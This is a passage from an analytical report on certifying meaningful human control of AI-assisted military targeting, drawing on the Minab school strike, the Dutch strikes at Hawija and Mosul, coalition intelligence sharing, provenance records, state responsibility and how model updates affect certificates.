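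The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it meets the definitions in international law and in Israeli directives.

Kahn and colleagues partly agree with Israel. In a footnote citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they say the reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably incorrect, and they attribute the results to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They give no review times of their own.

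Both sides agree that the database existed and that analysts used it in targeting. Nobody has published logs of how long analysts took, what they opened and how often they refused a target, so the allegation of 20 seconds and the assurance of independent examinations both remain unconfirmed. Nadibaidze and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders without privileged access can rarely identify the exact part such software played in a particular attack.

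Reliable logs of how long each review took would not show whether analysts had checked the intelligence. Twenty seconds may be enough for an analyst to confirm that a target is a man, but that check would not catch a man whom the system had wrongly marked as a militant, even if it lasted ten minutes. A certifier who recorded only duration would still rate the ten-minute review thirty times better than the twenty-second one.

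### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times said at least 168 people were killed, over 100 of them under 12. Other accounts give somewhat different totals. US military investigators said American forces had probably carried out the strike.

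The building's change of use was visible long before the attack. It stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, found that the wall separating them was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the images showed a football pitch and play markings, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The school also had a website.

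Much less is certain about why the building was still on a target list. The Pentagon had not released its findings by September 2026, when Bloomberg described them from interviews with unnamed officials. According to those officials, an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital system that was not connected to the main database for developing targets. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the database.

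The officials also described a hurried campaign. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the preparation that had taken hours in earlier wars, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and none of their members reviewed the site. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* also reports.

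These newspaper accounts agree closely, but they do not independently confirm one another because they all rely on the same Bloomberg report.

Nobody has established that AI chose the Minab school as a target. Küsters and Conradie wrote in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (April 2026) that it appeared increasingly certain that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had identified the school as a target while working inside Maven. Later reporting does not support this. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* describes a targeting process that continued to use an old military classification, and Zee News found no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

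Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". That may fairly describe its contract, but if staff believed Maven would catch old data, their training or the software's design had left them with a dangerous misunderstanding. A certificate could prevent some such misunderstandings by listing what the tool does not check, if officers see the list.

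Several of the tests in the previous section would not have helped. An officer could have opened an original satellite image, a named commander could have approved the target, and the software could have recorded both steps perfectly. But if the image was old, the officer would have learned little about the building's current use. A second source would have helped only if it was recent, such as a new photograph or the school's website. Another entry copied from the same database would have repeated the mistake.

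Speed is also only part of the explanation. Checking each of 1,000 targets for ten minutes would take about 167 hours of staff time, or 21 officers working one eight-hour shift, which Central Command could presumably have arranged. But ten minutes would have been enough only if the screen had shown the officers the 2019 note or a recent image. A thorough investigation of every site would have taken far longer.

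In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack on the school. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports. Neither the mission's conclusion nor the leaked findings can show what each officer saw before approving the strike, the information a certifier would most want.

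### What a certifier could measure

The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. She wanted testers to examine reliability and civilian protection under realistic time pressure, and to check whether operators can interrupt the system.

NATO's research organisation published a study of meaningful human control on 14 January 2026. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the study presents 17 ways of maintaining control, covering technical design, situational awareness and training. It treats control as something a whole organisation has to maintain throughout a system's life, so a single inspection of the software could not certify it.

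Boardman and McNeish describe the research group's earlier draft requirements, which are more specific about what to measure. They require, among other things, that users understand the situation and the state of the system. For the launcher tool, testers could pause a simulation without warning and ask the officer how old the image is, which sensors support the label and whether the tool has searched other databases. Officers at Central Command who expected Maven to find outdated intelligence would have got the last question wrong.

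Boardman and McNeish also want assessors to test systems together, because people may have control over each system but lose it when the systems interact. At Minab, each database could have passed its own inspection, because the fault was the missing connection between them.

The simplest measure is how long an officer has for each nomination at the headquarters' intended pace. Logs can record review time automatically, but they show only how long the nomination was open. A nomination may be open for ten minutes while the officer spends eight of them on the phone. A short review can also be adequate, since an officer may recognise a tractor instantly. Review time is therefore more useful as a condition for testers to vary in a trial than as a result to measure.

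**Evidence shown.** A laboratory can check whether the screen includes the original image, its date and any contrary reports. But an officer may not read them, and more information does not always help. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Testers should also record the order in which the information appears, because an officer who sees the word "launcher" before the photograph may find it hard to recognise that the photograph shows a combine harvester.

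The most direct test is to plant mistakes in the intelligence and count how many of them officers catch. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and afterwards shows the screener which ones were fake. A headquarters that tried this during a war would have to make it impossible for a planted target to be sent to a weapon, so exercises are a safer place to start.

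Such trials can easily make officers look better at checking than they are. Officers who expect planted errors will look harder, and people tend to miss things more often when they are rare. When the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers in 2005 to find tools in cluttered images, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. A trial in which a tenth of the nominations are wrong could therefore overstate how well officers would check a tool that is wrong 1% of the time.

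A more realistic trial that hid 100 mistakes among 10,000 nominations would take nearly 1,700 hours of officers' time, at ten minutes per nomination. Using fewer mistakes would make the result less certain. If officers caught 16 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would run from about 56% to 94%. If they caught 80 of 100, it would run from roughly 71% to 87%. Both intervals would be wider if a few careless officers accounted for most of the misses.

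Tests should also cover different kinds of mistake, because officers who are good at spotting mislabelled tractors may still approve a real building whose use changed years ago. Testers should plant outdated records, reports that share one origin and sites for which the tool gives no warning. They should also include difficult but correct nominations, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every mistake.

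Headquarters can collect **rejection rates** during normal operations with almost no extra work, but they are hard to interpret. The table is based on the earlier example, in which 10 of 100 nominations are wrong, and on the assumption that the first two reviewers never reject a correct one.

| Reviewer | Nominations rejected | Wrong nominations approved |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of mistakes | 8 | 2 |
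| Catches 20% of mistakes | 2 | 8 |
| Rejects 8 nominations at random | 8 | 9.2 on average |

The random reviewer has the same rejection rate as the best one and approves more wrong targets than anybody else. Requiring a rejection rate of, say, 8% would make this problem worse, because officers could meet it by rejecting whatever was at the bottom of the list. A low rate can also result from an accurate tool. If only 1% of its nominations were wrong, a perfect reviewer would reject 1%. Rejection rates are most useful as a warning. If an officer who usually rejects one nomination in twelve approves 300 in a row, someone should investigate.

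The results of any trial apply first to the people who took part. Kahn and colleagues gave cadets and the public the same task and the same kinds of advice, yet the public's estimated rate of following wrong advice was about twice the cadets'. B could not assume that its own officers would behave like those in A's trial, even with identical software. It could reuse A's planted mistakes and scoring, which would save a good deal of preparation, but it would need to test its own officers.

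The best evidence would come from real strikes, if armed forces investigated enough of them to learn how often reviewers had missed a mistake. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told the September hearing that the Pentagon should collect such data, and questioned how far it was verifying the accuracy of its strikes. This looks unlikely, as the Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and had stopped funding a platform for the data. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties should state whether AI was involved. That would be a small start, but it would miss strikes where nobody reported the deaths.

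### Can AI improve the human check?

Minab is probably the best argument that software can help check intelligence. The evidence that the building had become a school was in satellite images, in an analyst's note and on the internet. People reviewed the site more than once but did not correct the database. Software could compare old and new images of every site on a target list, search other intelligence systems for contrary notes and look for a school's website, and it would check the nine-hundredth site as thoroughly as the first. Feldstein told the hearing that AI can help to verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery.

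Palantir appears to have drawn the same conclusion. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify the target. Zee News reports that a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the functions had already found some anomalies. No published test shows how many bad targets they catch or how often they raise false alarms.

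Defenders of AI support can also argue that the alternative is more often a tired analyst with an old database than a calm expert with plenty of time. Küsters and Conradie reply that there is no evidence that AI-enabled targeting, as armed forces now use it, reduces civilian casualties, and that precision is of little use if the pace leaves nobody time to catch mistakes. They object mainly to how armed forces use the software. An army could use the hours the software saves to check doubtful targets or to attack more targets.

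An AI checker would also need separate evidence. If it read only the main targeting database, it would have found a military site at Minab, just as the staff did. Officers might also check less carefully because they knew the checker was there. Suppose the checker catches 5 of the 10 wrong nominations in the illustration. If officers still catch 80% of the other 5, only 1 gets through. If they become less careful and catch 40%, 3 get through, more than the 2 that careful officers would have missed without a checker.

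Some evidence never gets into a database. The hearing opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader who met two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk in 2004. He saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Software with data only on the gun and the car could reasonably have classified them as a threat. An officer at a distant headquarters would not have seen the man's face either, so the story is better evidence for relying on people close to the target than for human review in general.

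One way to keep officers alert is to have them record their own judgment before they see the software's assessment. The software would then prompt them to reconsider only if its assessment differed from theirs or it had found something they had not opened. Kahn and colleagues cite research favouring designs that make people verify the output themselves. But people may cling to their first answer, as the crew of the Vincennes did, so a certifier should test this sequence before recommending it.

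Allies could settle part of the argument with one trial. Three groups of officers would review the same nominations, including outdated records, at the pace the headquarters planned to sustain in a war. One group would work without AI advice, one with the targeting tool, and one with the tool and a separate checker. Testers would count the wrong targets each group approved and the correct ones it rejected. If the third group did best, B would have a good reason to add the checker. Whether B could also drop the drone would still depend on the reason for its second-source rule.

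## What happens when one ally acts on another's AI-assisted intelligence?

B's officer may never see A's tool. A can run the software, approve the nomination under its own rules and pass B a finished product: coordinates, a picture, the words "rocket launcher" and an estimate of the damage. If B's aircraft then attack, B has the duty to verify the target. But the product may not show B's officer which parts a person checked and which came straight from the software.

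Coalitions have long had procedures for refusing an ally's target. These procedures work well only when the target file includes the information that would lead a state to object. The Netherlands encountered this problem in Iraq, apparently in a case that did not involve AI.

### How a state refuses a target

A national caveat is a limit a state places on how a coalition may use its forces or its intelligence. Germany, for example, kept most of its troops in the north of Afghanistan during NATO's campaign there. Governments may also insist on approving particular strikes. During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, France objected to several targets in Belgrade, including bridges.

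In many air campaigns the objection comes from a "red card holder", an officer who can refuse a target on behalf of a government. The Defensiestaf's *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026), a Dutch defence staff investigation of a strike in 2016, describes how this worked in Operation Inherent Resolve, the American-led campaign against ISIS in Iraq and Syria:

1. Coalition staff turned the campaign's aims into groups of targets, such as headquarters or bomb factories, and collected intelligence on each one.
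2. They compared the intelligence with the law of war and the operation's mandate, and estimated the damage to civilians. A board under the commander of the air operations centre in Qatar decided whether that damage was proportionate.
3. The board offered the targets to the national red card holders, who checked them against their own rules of engagement and legal obligations. They could ask for more intelligence before accepting or refusing.
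4. Accepted targets went into the daily orders. The squadron planned its route but could not depart from the coalition's instructions on where and how to hit the target.
5. Pilots and coalition analysts assessed the damage afterwards.

The red card holder takes orders from a national government, not from the coalition commander, so no foreign general can overrule a refusal. But by the third step, other people have already labelled the building and estimated who would die in a strike.

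The Netherlands has since strengthened the role. In the second Dutch deployment, in 2018, a "national approval authority" worked with a pilot, a lawyer and an intelligence officer. According to the Ministerie van Defensie's letter to parliament, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2025), the new authority has to consent to each strike, whereas a red card holder could only block one. This means a strike can no longer go ahead if a distracted officer says nothing.

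Both arrangements work well for caveats about the strike itself. If the plan involves cluster munitions, a German representative can see that and refuse. B's second-source rule is harder to apply because it concerns how A came to believe that the object was a launcher, which B's representative might not learn even from reading the whole file.

### What the Netherlands could not check at Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an ISIS car-bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. Explosives stored there caused a second blast that flattened the surrounding industrial zone and part of a neighbouring residential district. At least 70 civilians died. The case is relevant because one state attacked based on another's finished intelligence. The published findings do not mention AI, and it may not have been used.

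A committee led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported on the strike in January 2025. The Dutch and the rest of the coalition had known that the site held explosives and that a second explosion was possible. The committee found that the Dutch and American militaries should also have known that people lived in the industrial zone, where displaced families had added to the population. The intelligence services had missed how much explosive the sheds contained, and the calculations before the strike predicted no civilian deaths.

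The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija concluded that the Dutch detachment relied entirely on American intelligence and could hardly weigh it independently. In an addendum, the committee (2026) added evidence from papers that the defence ministry had previously withheld. On 31 October 2014, the director of Dutch military intelligence had warned the chief of defence that Dutch staff at coalition headquarters could not see the data behind the American assessments. That same month, a Dutch officer in Qatar wrote that he had to take the damage estimate for another strike on trust because he was not allowed to see the calculations. Only the Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) shared intelligence with one another. The Dutch still made their own legal assessment of each strike, but they had to assume that the facts behind it were correct.

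The Dutch were partly responsible for their weak position. The Americans had told them what staff the air operations centre needed, yet at the time of the strike the Netherlands had neither a legal adviser nor a military intelligence officer there. Dutch military intelligence estimated that a stronger position would take dozens of extra full-time posts, a few million euros and nine months to a year, but the government had already told parliament how many people it would send.

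Dutch officers did take one precaution, for which the committee praised them. They asked the Americans to move the attack from 9 p.m. to just before midnight, when fewer people would be on the streets. They could question the time of the attack because it was in the file, but the file did not include the quantity of explosives.

The committee thought that a better-staffed team could have assessed the American intelligence and the choice of weapon more carefully. The government replied that the committee had not concluded that the outcome would have been different. That is fair, because full access to American files would not have revealed explosives that American analysts had not noticed. However, an intelligence officer might have asked how anyone had estimated the quantity of explosives, and a vague answer would have been a reason to wait. Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly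 2015 Hawija airstrike* reports that the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, later apologised in Iraq for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence". The committee also criticised the Netherlands' inability to judge the intelligence it was given.

### A complete file that was wrong

The Mosul strike is in some ways more worrying for anyone designing a certificate. By March 2016 the Dutch had a legal adviser at the air operations centre. The coalition offered them a target on the university campus, a building it had labelled an ISIS headquarters with no civilian use. The red card holder consulted intelligence staff, liaison officers and the lawyer. None of them saw a gap in the information, so he asked no further questions.

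The building was probably housing families. According to the Defensiestaf, the strike probably killed two men, four women and a child, all of whom it presumes were civilians. The investigators found no procedural errors. They considered the building a legitimate target given the information available at the time, but not given what is known today.

The intelligence and the damage estimate both dated from 1 February, 50 days before the attack. The investigators now recommend that planners consider how old the last update is. They also found that the coalition had wrongly treated two adjoining buildings, probably separated by a wall, as one. The file raised no suspicion partly because it looked like the files for earlier targets. AI tools can easily produce files that look alike, since a language model can write the same confident summary for a well-documented headquarters and for a block of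 flats.

### The launcher crosses a border

Suppose A's tool nominates the launcher near the farmhouse and A's staff approve the target under A's rules. A has no aircraft nearby, so it offers the target to B.

Before sending the intelligence to B, A's intelligence staff prepare a one-page version that B is allowed to read. They remove the satellite's name and the text of the intercept, which would reveal what A can photograph and hear, and write "confirmed by multiple sources" instead.

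Suppose ally A sends ally B an AI-assisted intelligence report on a farmhouse, marked "confirmed." A uses that word to mean that an officer and a lawyer agreed, while B uses it to mean that somebody checked a source the tool had not produced. B's officer cannot tell from the report which meaning applies, whether a person or a program connected the report's radio call with its image, or whether anyone looked for people in the farmhouse.

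The difference could be large. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 10 of every 100 nominations are wrong, and that A's officers never reject a correct one. If they catch eight of the mistakes, B receives 92 nominations, of which 2 are wrong. If they catch only two, B receives 98, of which 8 are wrong. B's risk of attacking the wrong object is then nearly four times as high, even though each page it receives looks the same. A's officers might also check less carefully because B will fly the mission and presumably do its own checks, and B's officers might check less carefully because A has already approved the target.

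B could ask a third ally, C, whether it knows of the launcher. C says yes, because A sent it the same page last week. If C has also left out its sources, B may count this as independent confirmation. Software that warns officers when two reports share a sensor cannot help if the allies deleted any mention of the sensor from both.

Asking A is the obvious remedy, but it takes time and a working connection. Hart imagines a battle in the Baltic in which a Swedish corvette, a Norwegian F-35 and Finnish ground forces lose contact with headquarters and share data they have processed themselves. The Norwegian pilot could not then ask a Finnish analyst what "confirmed" meant, so the explanation would have to be sent with the target data.

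### What a provenance record would have to carry

A provenance record is data attached to a piece of intelligence that shows its sources, the AI processing applied to it and who checked it. For B to apply its own rules to A's nomination, the record would need at least these entries:

| Entry | What B could learn from it | Why A might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of each source and when A collected it | Whether the evidence is recent and comes from more than one sensor | It may reveal satellites, intercepts or informants |
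| Steps done by AI, with the configuration and confidence score | Whether the certificate covers this use of the tool | It may help an enemy to deceive the model |
| What each person opened, checked and decided | Whether A's check satisfies B's rule | It may identify staff or expose hurried reviews |
| Contrary evidence, and searches nobody made | What B still has to look for | It may come from another ally that has not agreed to share it |
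| Inputs and assumptions behind the damage estimate | Whether B can rely on it when judging proportionality | It may contain secret data on weapons |
| Limits on use, and who authorised the release | Whether B may use the intelligence for an attack | Usually no strong reason |

At Mosul, the first entry would have shown the 50-day gap. That might not have changed anything, since the documents gave the cut-off date and nobody seems to have treated it as a reason to look again. B's software could make such a date harder to ignore, for example by blocking approval when the newest image is more than a week old.

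NATO already has technical standards for attaching security labels to data, STANAG 4774 and 4778. Computers use these labels to determine who may open a file, but the labels don't record how the file was produced. A digital signature could also prove that the page came from A and that nobody had altered it. But Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that today's protocols for AI agents can establish that an agent had technical permission to act without establishing the legal authority behind the action. They are writing about AI agents generally, but the same gap would exist here, because a valid signature from A's headquarters would not show that the person who released the nomination had the authority to approve targets for lethal attack.

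Classification is the larger obstacle, because B needs to know about A's sources and methods, which intelligence services protect most closely. A can reasonably refuse to disclose that a satellite passed over the farmhouse at 1:42 p.m., because if this leaked, the enemy could hide its launchers from the next pass.

Allies could get around some of this by giving every image or intercept a random code and keeping that code in every report derived from it. B could then see that A's nomination and C's confirmation came from the same image without learning which satellite took it, but only if C preserved A's codes. A record should also distinguish "none" from "withheld". An officer who sees a blank under "contrary evidence" may assume there was none, while one who sees "withheld" knows to ask.

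Alternatively, one of B's officers could work inside A's headquarters, read the full record there and tell B only whether the nomination meets B's rules. The Dutch Ministry of Defence now wants to place its approval teams, when possible, where the necessary information comes together. It concedes that this depends on whether its partners are willing, and they may have good reasons to refuse.

Allies should also keep the record after the attack and continue to share information in both directions. American investigators finished their report on Hawija on 25 September 2015, but the Netherlands did not receive it until 22 January 2016. In the Mosul case, US Central Command received an allegation of civilian deaths in 2017, judged it not credible and did not tell the Dutch. It stood by that judgment in 2025.

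The Dutch kept poor records too. The defence ministry told the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija that staff had overwritten the F-16 video from the morning after the strike, but it was found at an air base in March 2025. Investigators also disagree about the commander's written report. The committee thinks he should have included his suspicion that civilians had died. Rijksoverheid's *Uitkomsten bekend naar extra onderzoeken Nederlandse wapeninzet Hawija in 2015* (2026) reports that a separate inquiry by three outsiders found he had written it carefully, completely and truthfully, given the rules and practice of the time. A provenance record with an entry marked "doubts" would leave less room for such disputes than a general instruction to report the facts.

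### Does the helper share responsibility?

The state that carries out an attack is responsible for it, whoever nominated the target. An ally that supplied intelligence may also be responsible under Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice accepted in 2007 that Article 16 reflects customary law.

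Article 16 sets two conditions. The helping state must know the circumstances of the wrongful act, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if the helping state committed it. The commission's commentary adds that the state must give its help with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. Lawyers disagree about whether this requires intent or only knowledge.

Suppose instead that B gives A the drone video, and A uses it to attack the launcher without a second source. If B's second-source rule is only national policy, A has done nothing internationally wrongful by ignoring it, so B cannot be responsible under Article 16 for helping. If B believes the law of war itself requires the second source, then by its own reasoning it may have helped A break the law. B's government therefore has a practical reason to decide whether its rule is national policy or its reading of the law of war.

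The second condition can produce odd results when allies have joined different treaties. If the United States supplied coordinates for a German attack with cluster munitions, Germany would violate the treaty banning them. The United States would not be responsible under Article 16 for that violation, because it has not joined the treaty and could lawfully use the weapons itself.

Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions may require more. It obliges states to respect the conventions and to "ensure respect" for them "in all circumstances". The ICRC reads this as a duty to refrain from helping others violate the conventions and to do what is reasonably possible to stop them, especially partners in a joint operation. The United States denies that states have a general legal duty to make other states comply. If the ICRC is right, once A learned that B's officers never looked at the farmhouses, it would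 have to raise the matter with B and perhaps stop sending nominations. On the American view, raising it would be good policy, but Article 1 would not require it.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a related problem in its Ramstein judgment of 15 July 2025. Two Yemeni men had lost relatives in a 2012 American drone strike. They argued that Germany had to do more to ensure the United States respected international law when it used Ramstein, an air base in Germany with a satellite relay station for drone operations. The court rejected their complaint but accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad from another state's attacks. The duty arises if there is a sufficient connection with German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international humanitarian law or human rights law.

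The court did not find such a danger. It left the German government considerable room to judge whether the American interpretation of the law was defensible, and it did not have to settle whether the relay station created a sufficient connection. A single mistaken strike would probably not meet the court's test, but a long series of unlawful strikes based on the same faulty practice might. Supplying the nomination also seems a closer connection than relaying a signal, though the judgment did not concern intelligence sharing and German courts might treat it differently.

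### Would a certificate help a state that says it did not know?

A certificate affects state B much as it affects an individual commander. It gives B a reason beyond A's assurance to trust nominations made within the tested conditions. It also makes it harder for B to plead ignorance if it acts on nominations made outside those conditions.

A provenance record is riskier for B, because it concerns the particular target. If the record shows that nobody in A's headquarters opened the image, a prosecutor or court could ask why B attacked anyway.

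Declining the record to avoid knowing what it contains would be a poor strategy for a cautious government lawyer, because a file marked "withheld" may itself be one of the reasons for doubt that a commander must not ignore. In a 2016 paper for the research institute Chatham House, Harriet Moynihan argued that a state which deliberately avoids learning the facts should count as having knowledge under Article 16. Her view is not settled law, but it is persuasive, because otherwise the states that asked the fewest questions would have the best defence.

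B can know a tool's general error rate without knowing that a particular attack is unlawful. A certificate stating that 2% of nominations are wrong doesn't tell B that a particular "launcher" is a combine harvester. Many such mistakes will not violate the law in any case. The certificate is more likely to count against B if mistakes accumulate. If the certified error rate was 2% and B's own investigations found 10% over six months, B could no longer rely on the certified rate, and its continued use of the tool would begin to look like a choice to accept the higher one.

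On balance, a certificate should help a state that reads it and acts on its warnings. Allies could reduce the temptation to avoid the record by automatically attaching it to each target nomination, so that no official has to decide whether to ask for it.

### When allies stop sharing

States can also avoid complicity by withholding intelligence. In September 2025, American forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs. On 11 November, CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that the United Kingdom had stopped giving the United States intelligence about such boats because it considered the attacks illegal and did not want to be complicit in them. The British government did not comment, as is its usual practice on intelligence, and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the story false.

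In October 2025, the heads of both Dutch intelligence services told *de Volkskrant* on the record that they sometimes no longer shared information with the United States. They mentioned the risk of political interference and concern for human rights, but did not say which information they were withholding or link the decision to the boat strikes. It is therefore publicly confirmed that an ally limited its sharing, but not that the United Kingdom did so over the legality of particular strikes.

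An ally can easily withhold a report that an analyst has to send, but withholding data is harder once it is in a shared AI tool. If B shares radar tracks for rescuing ships and A's software uses them to rank boats for attack, B's intelligence has contributed to a strike even though B never sent a target. B would need a caveat that stays with the data through every later step, including summaries and rankings.

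Under the safest rule, a nomination would inherit the strictest caveat on any of its sources, but that could make the tool almost useless. Suppose 5% of the items in a database carry a ban on lethal use and a typical nomination draws on 20 items. If the bans are spread at random, about 64% of nominations would include at least one restricted item. Allies could instead have the software rebuild each nomination without the restricted data and check whether enough evidence remained. An officer would then see a weaker case for attacking the launcher, based only on data that A was free to use.

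### What is left of trust?

Many officers would say that this holds AI to a higher standard than allies have ever held one another. The Dutch Ministry of Defence calls mutual trust in partners and their methods fundamental to military operations. No country the size of the Netherlands can collect its own intelligence worldwide, and every state, including the Netherlands, conceals its sources. The Dutch also supplied intelligence, although in December 2014 a Dutch liaison officer complained that his country had not yet shared any with the coalition and that its partners were waiting for some. If B refused every target whose origins it could not inspect, it would be of little use in a coalition.

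This is a strong reply, and Hawija does not refute it. The Dutch flew about 3,000 missions over Iraq and Syria in two deployments and used weapons more than 2,100 times, so they could not have investigated each target from scratch.

But trusting an ally has usually meant trusting people whose training and habits the other side knew something about. If B's officer doubted a report, an analyst in A's headquarters could explain why the shape looked like a launcher. With a machine-learning tool, there may be no such analyst, and the person who released the report may know only that the model gave it a high score. Further questions will not get a better answer.

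Allies that use the same AI model will tend to share its errors, whereas two analysts might have corrected each other. A red card holder who sees five files a day can phone about the occasional one, but this would be harder with the hundreds of targets a day that Hart wants NATO to attack.

Software could make trust easier to justify by logging each step as it happens, since people rarely write down every source they used and every doubt they had. A well-designed tool could give B a better account of the launcher than the Dutch received of the sheds at Hawija, if A agreed to release it.

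The Dutch government has promised to tell parliament, before a mission likely to involve force, if Dutch personnel cannot see enough of their partners' intelligence and the government has accepted that risk. Allies could apply the same practice to AI by agreeing in advance which entries of the provenance record they will share and which they will always withhold. Where A withholds too much, B can treat the nomination as a tip and send its own drone to check. That would work for a launcher under some trees, but a drone over Hawija would probably not have shown how much explosive was in the sheds.

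## What do updates, secrecy and supplier control do to a certificate?

Even if A sends a full provenance record with the launcher nomination, B's certificate helps only if A is still running the software it covers. If A has since installed a new image model and used it to find the launcher, the certificate is still accurate about the old model but does not cover the new one.

A certificate has to be this narrow because tests of one machine-learning model are weak evidence about its successor. NATO's planned Innovation Badge would have the same limit.

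The break between versions is especially sharp for large language models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes how the company's Claude models reach military users. Anthropic cannot update a deployed model like ordinary software, so it trains a new model that completely replaces the old one. Before staff may use the new model, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its responses with baselines and human answers.

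### What makes a configuration new

Forces can also change a targeting tool without altering the model. The table shows roughly how much testing each kind of change would require.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Results that probably still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New image model | Recognition in every certified condition, and trials with officers | Approval lock, access controls |
| New data source, such as drone video | False alarms, source tracing and the second-source lock | Recognition from the older sources |
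| Lower confidence threshold | False alarms, and how many nominations the staff can handle | Approval lock, records |
| New screen layout | Trials with officers | Recognition by the model |
| New theatre | Recognition of local vehicles, terrain and disguises, and stop orders over local radio links | Approval lock, records |

A move to a new theatre is easy to overlook because it requires no engineering work. A headquarters might test the tool in northern Europe and then take it to a desert, where the launchers are a different make and crews hide them inside lorries. The commanders who decide on the move may never have read the conditions on the certificate. The supplier could program the tool to warn anyone who uses it outside the certified region or on an uncertified type of target.

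Test results can also become outdated when a tool stays in the district where it was tested. If an enemy learns to disguise launchers as combine harvesters, last year's results may be worthless even there. A certificate should therefore have an expiry date even if nobody plans to update the tool.

### One update, two verdicts

Suppose the supplier releases version 2 of the launcher tool, which has a new image model and, unlike version 1, automatically adds drone video to each nomination.

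A's test centre runs both versions on 500 pictures of launchers, 400 in the open and 100 under trees. Version 1 recognises 376 of those in the open and 80 of those under trees, or 91.2% overall. Version 2 recognises 396 and 70, or 93.2%. Version 2 is worse at finding launchers under trees, like the one near the farmhouse, but an official who saw only the totals would approve it. Testers should compare the versions in each condition and look at the pictures that version 1 got right and version 2 got wrong.

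The drone video makes little difference to A, whose rules do not require a second source, but it may be the most important part of the update for B. Under a strict version of B's rule, an officer cannot confirm a nomination with video that the tool has already used to produce it. So although the update has improved the nominations, it has also removed B's usual way of checking them. A could reasonably call this change immaterial while B calls it material.

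Somebody has to settle such disagreements. The supplier knows best what it changed but has a commercial reason to describe the change as small. If any ally could declare a change material for everyone, one slow ministry could hold up all the others. With a common core and national annexes, A's test centre could decide which core tests to repeat, and each state could do the same for its own annex. The allies should agree in advance that a new model is always a material change. B would also need release notes that list changes to data sources, since it could not detect its problem from accuracy figures alone.

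In the meantime, A can adopt version 2 while B stays on version 1. The shared headquarters then has two lists of nominations, and A's list may include launchers that B's officers cannot see on theirs. Each nomination has to be labelled with the version that produced it so that B can treat those from version 2 as uncertified. The supplier also has to keep version 1 running and fix its security flaws. Unless the contract requires this, B may have to either adopt version 2 or stop using the tool.

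American policy will make such gaps more common. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon ordered officials to arrange for forces to receive the latest AI models within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). Suppose a supplier releases a model every 60 days, A fields each one after 30 days, and B then needs 45 days to retest it. A and B would be using the same version for only 15 days out of every 60. Early access would help the alliance more than most promises of faster paperwork. If A gave B access to each model on the day of release, B would finish retesting 15 days after A fielded it, and they would be using the same version for 45 days out of every 60.

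The memorandum argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This argument has some merit for the launcher tool. Version 2 finds 20 more launchers in the open, and people in a town within their range would want the update immediately. But updating quickly would not help a commander who is looking for a launcher under trees, because version 2 is worse than the older version at finding those.

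### Recognition inside one government

On 28 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum ordering the armed services to recognise one another's approvals of counter-drone equipment. According to the Pentagon's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, the services may not repeat a weapons safety review if the system, configuration and use case are the same, "unless a material change creates a new risk".

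That wording requires a service to show both that a change is material and that it creates a new risk. An engineer can often work out the risk of a changed mechanical part from its design, but people usually discover the risk of a changed machine-learning model by repeating the test. If A's test centre had needed proof of a new risk before testing version 2, nobody would have known that it was worse under trees. The announcement also does not define "material".

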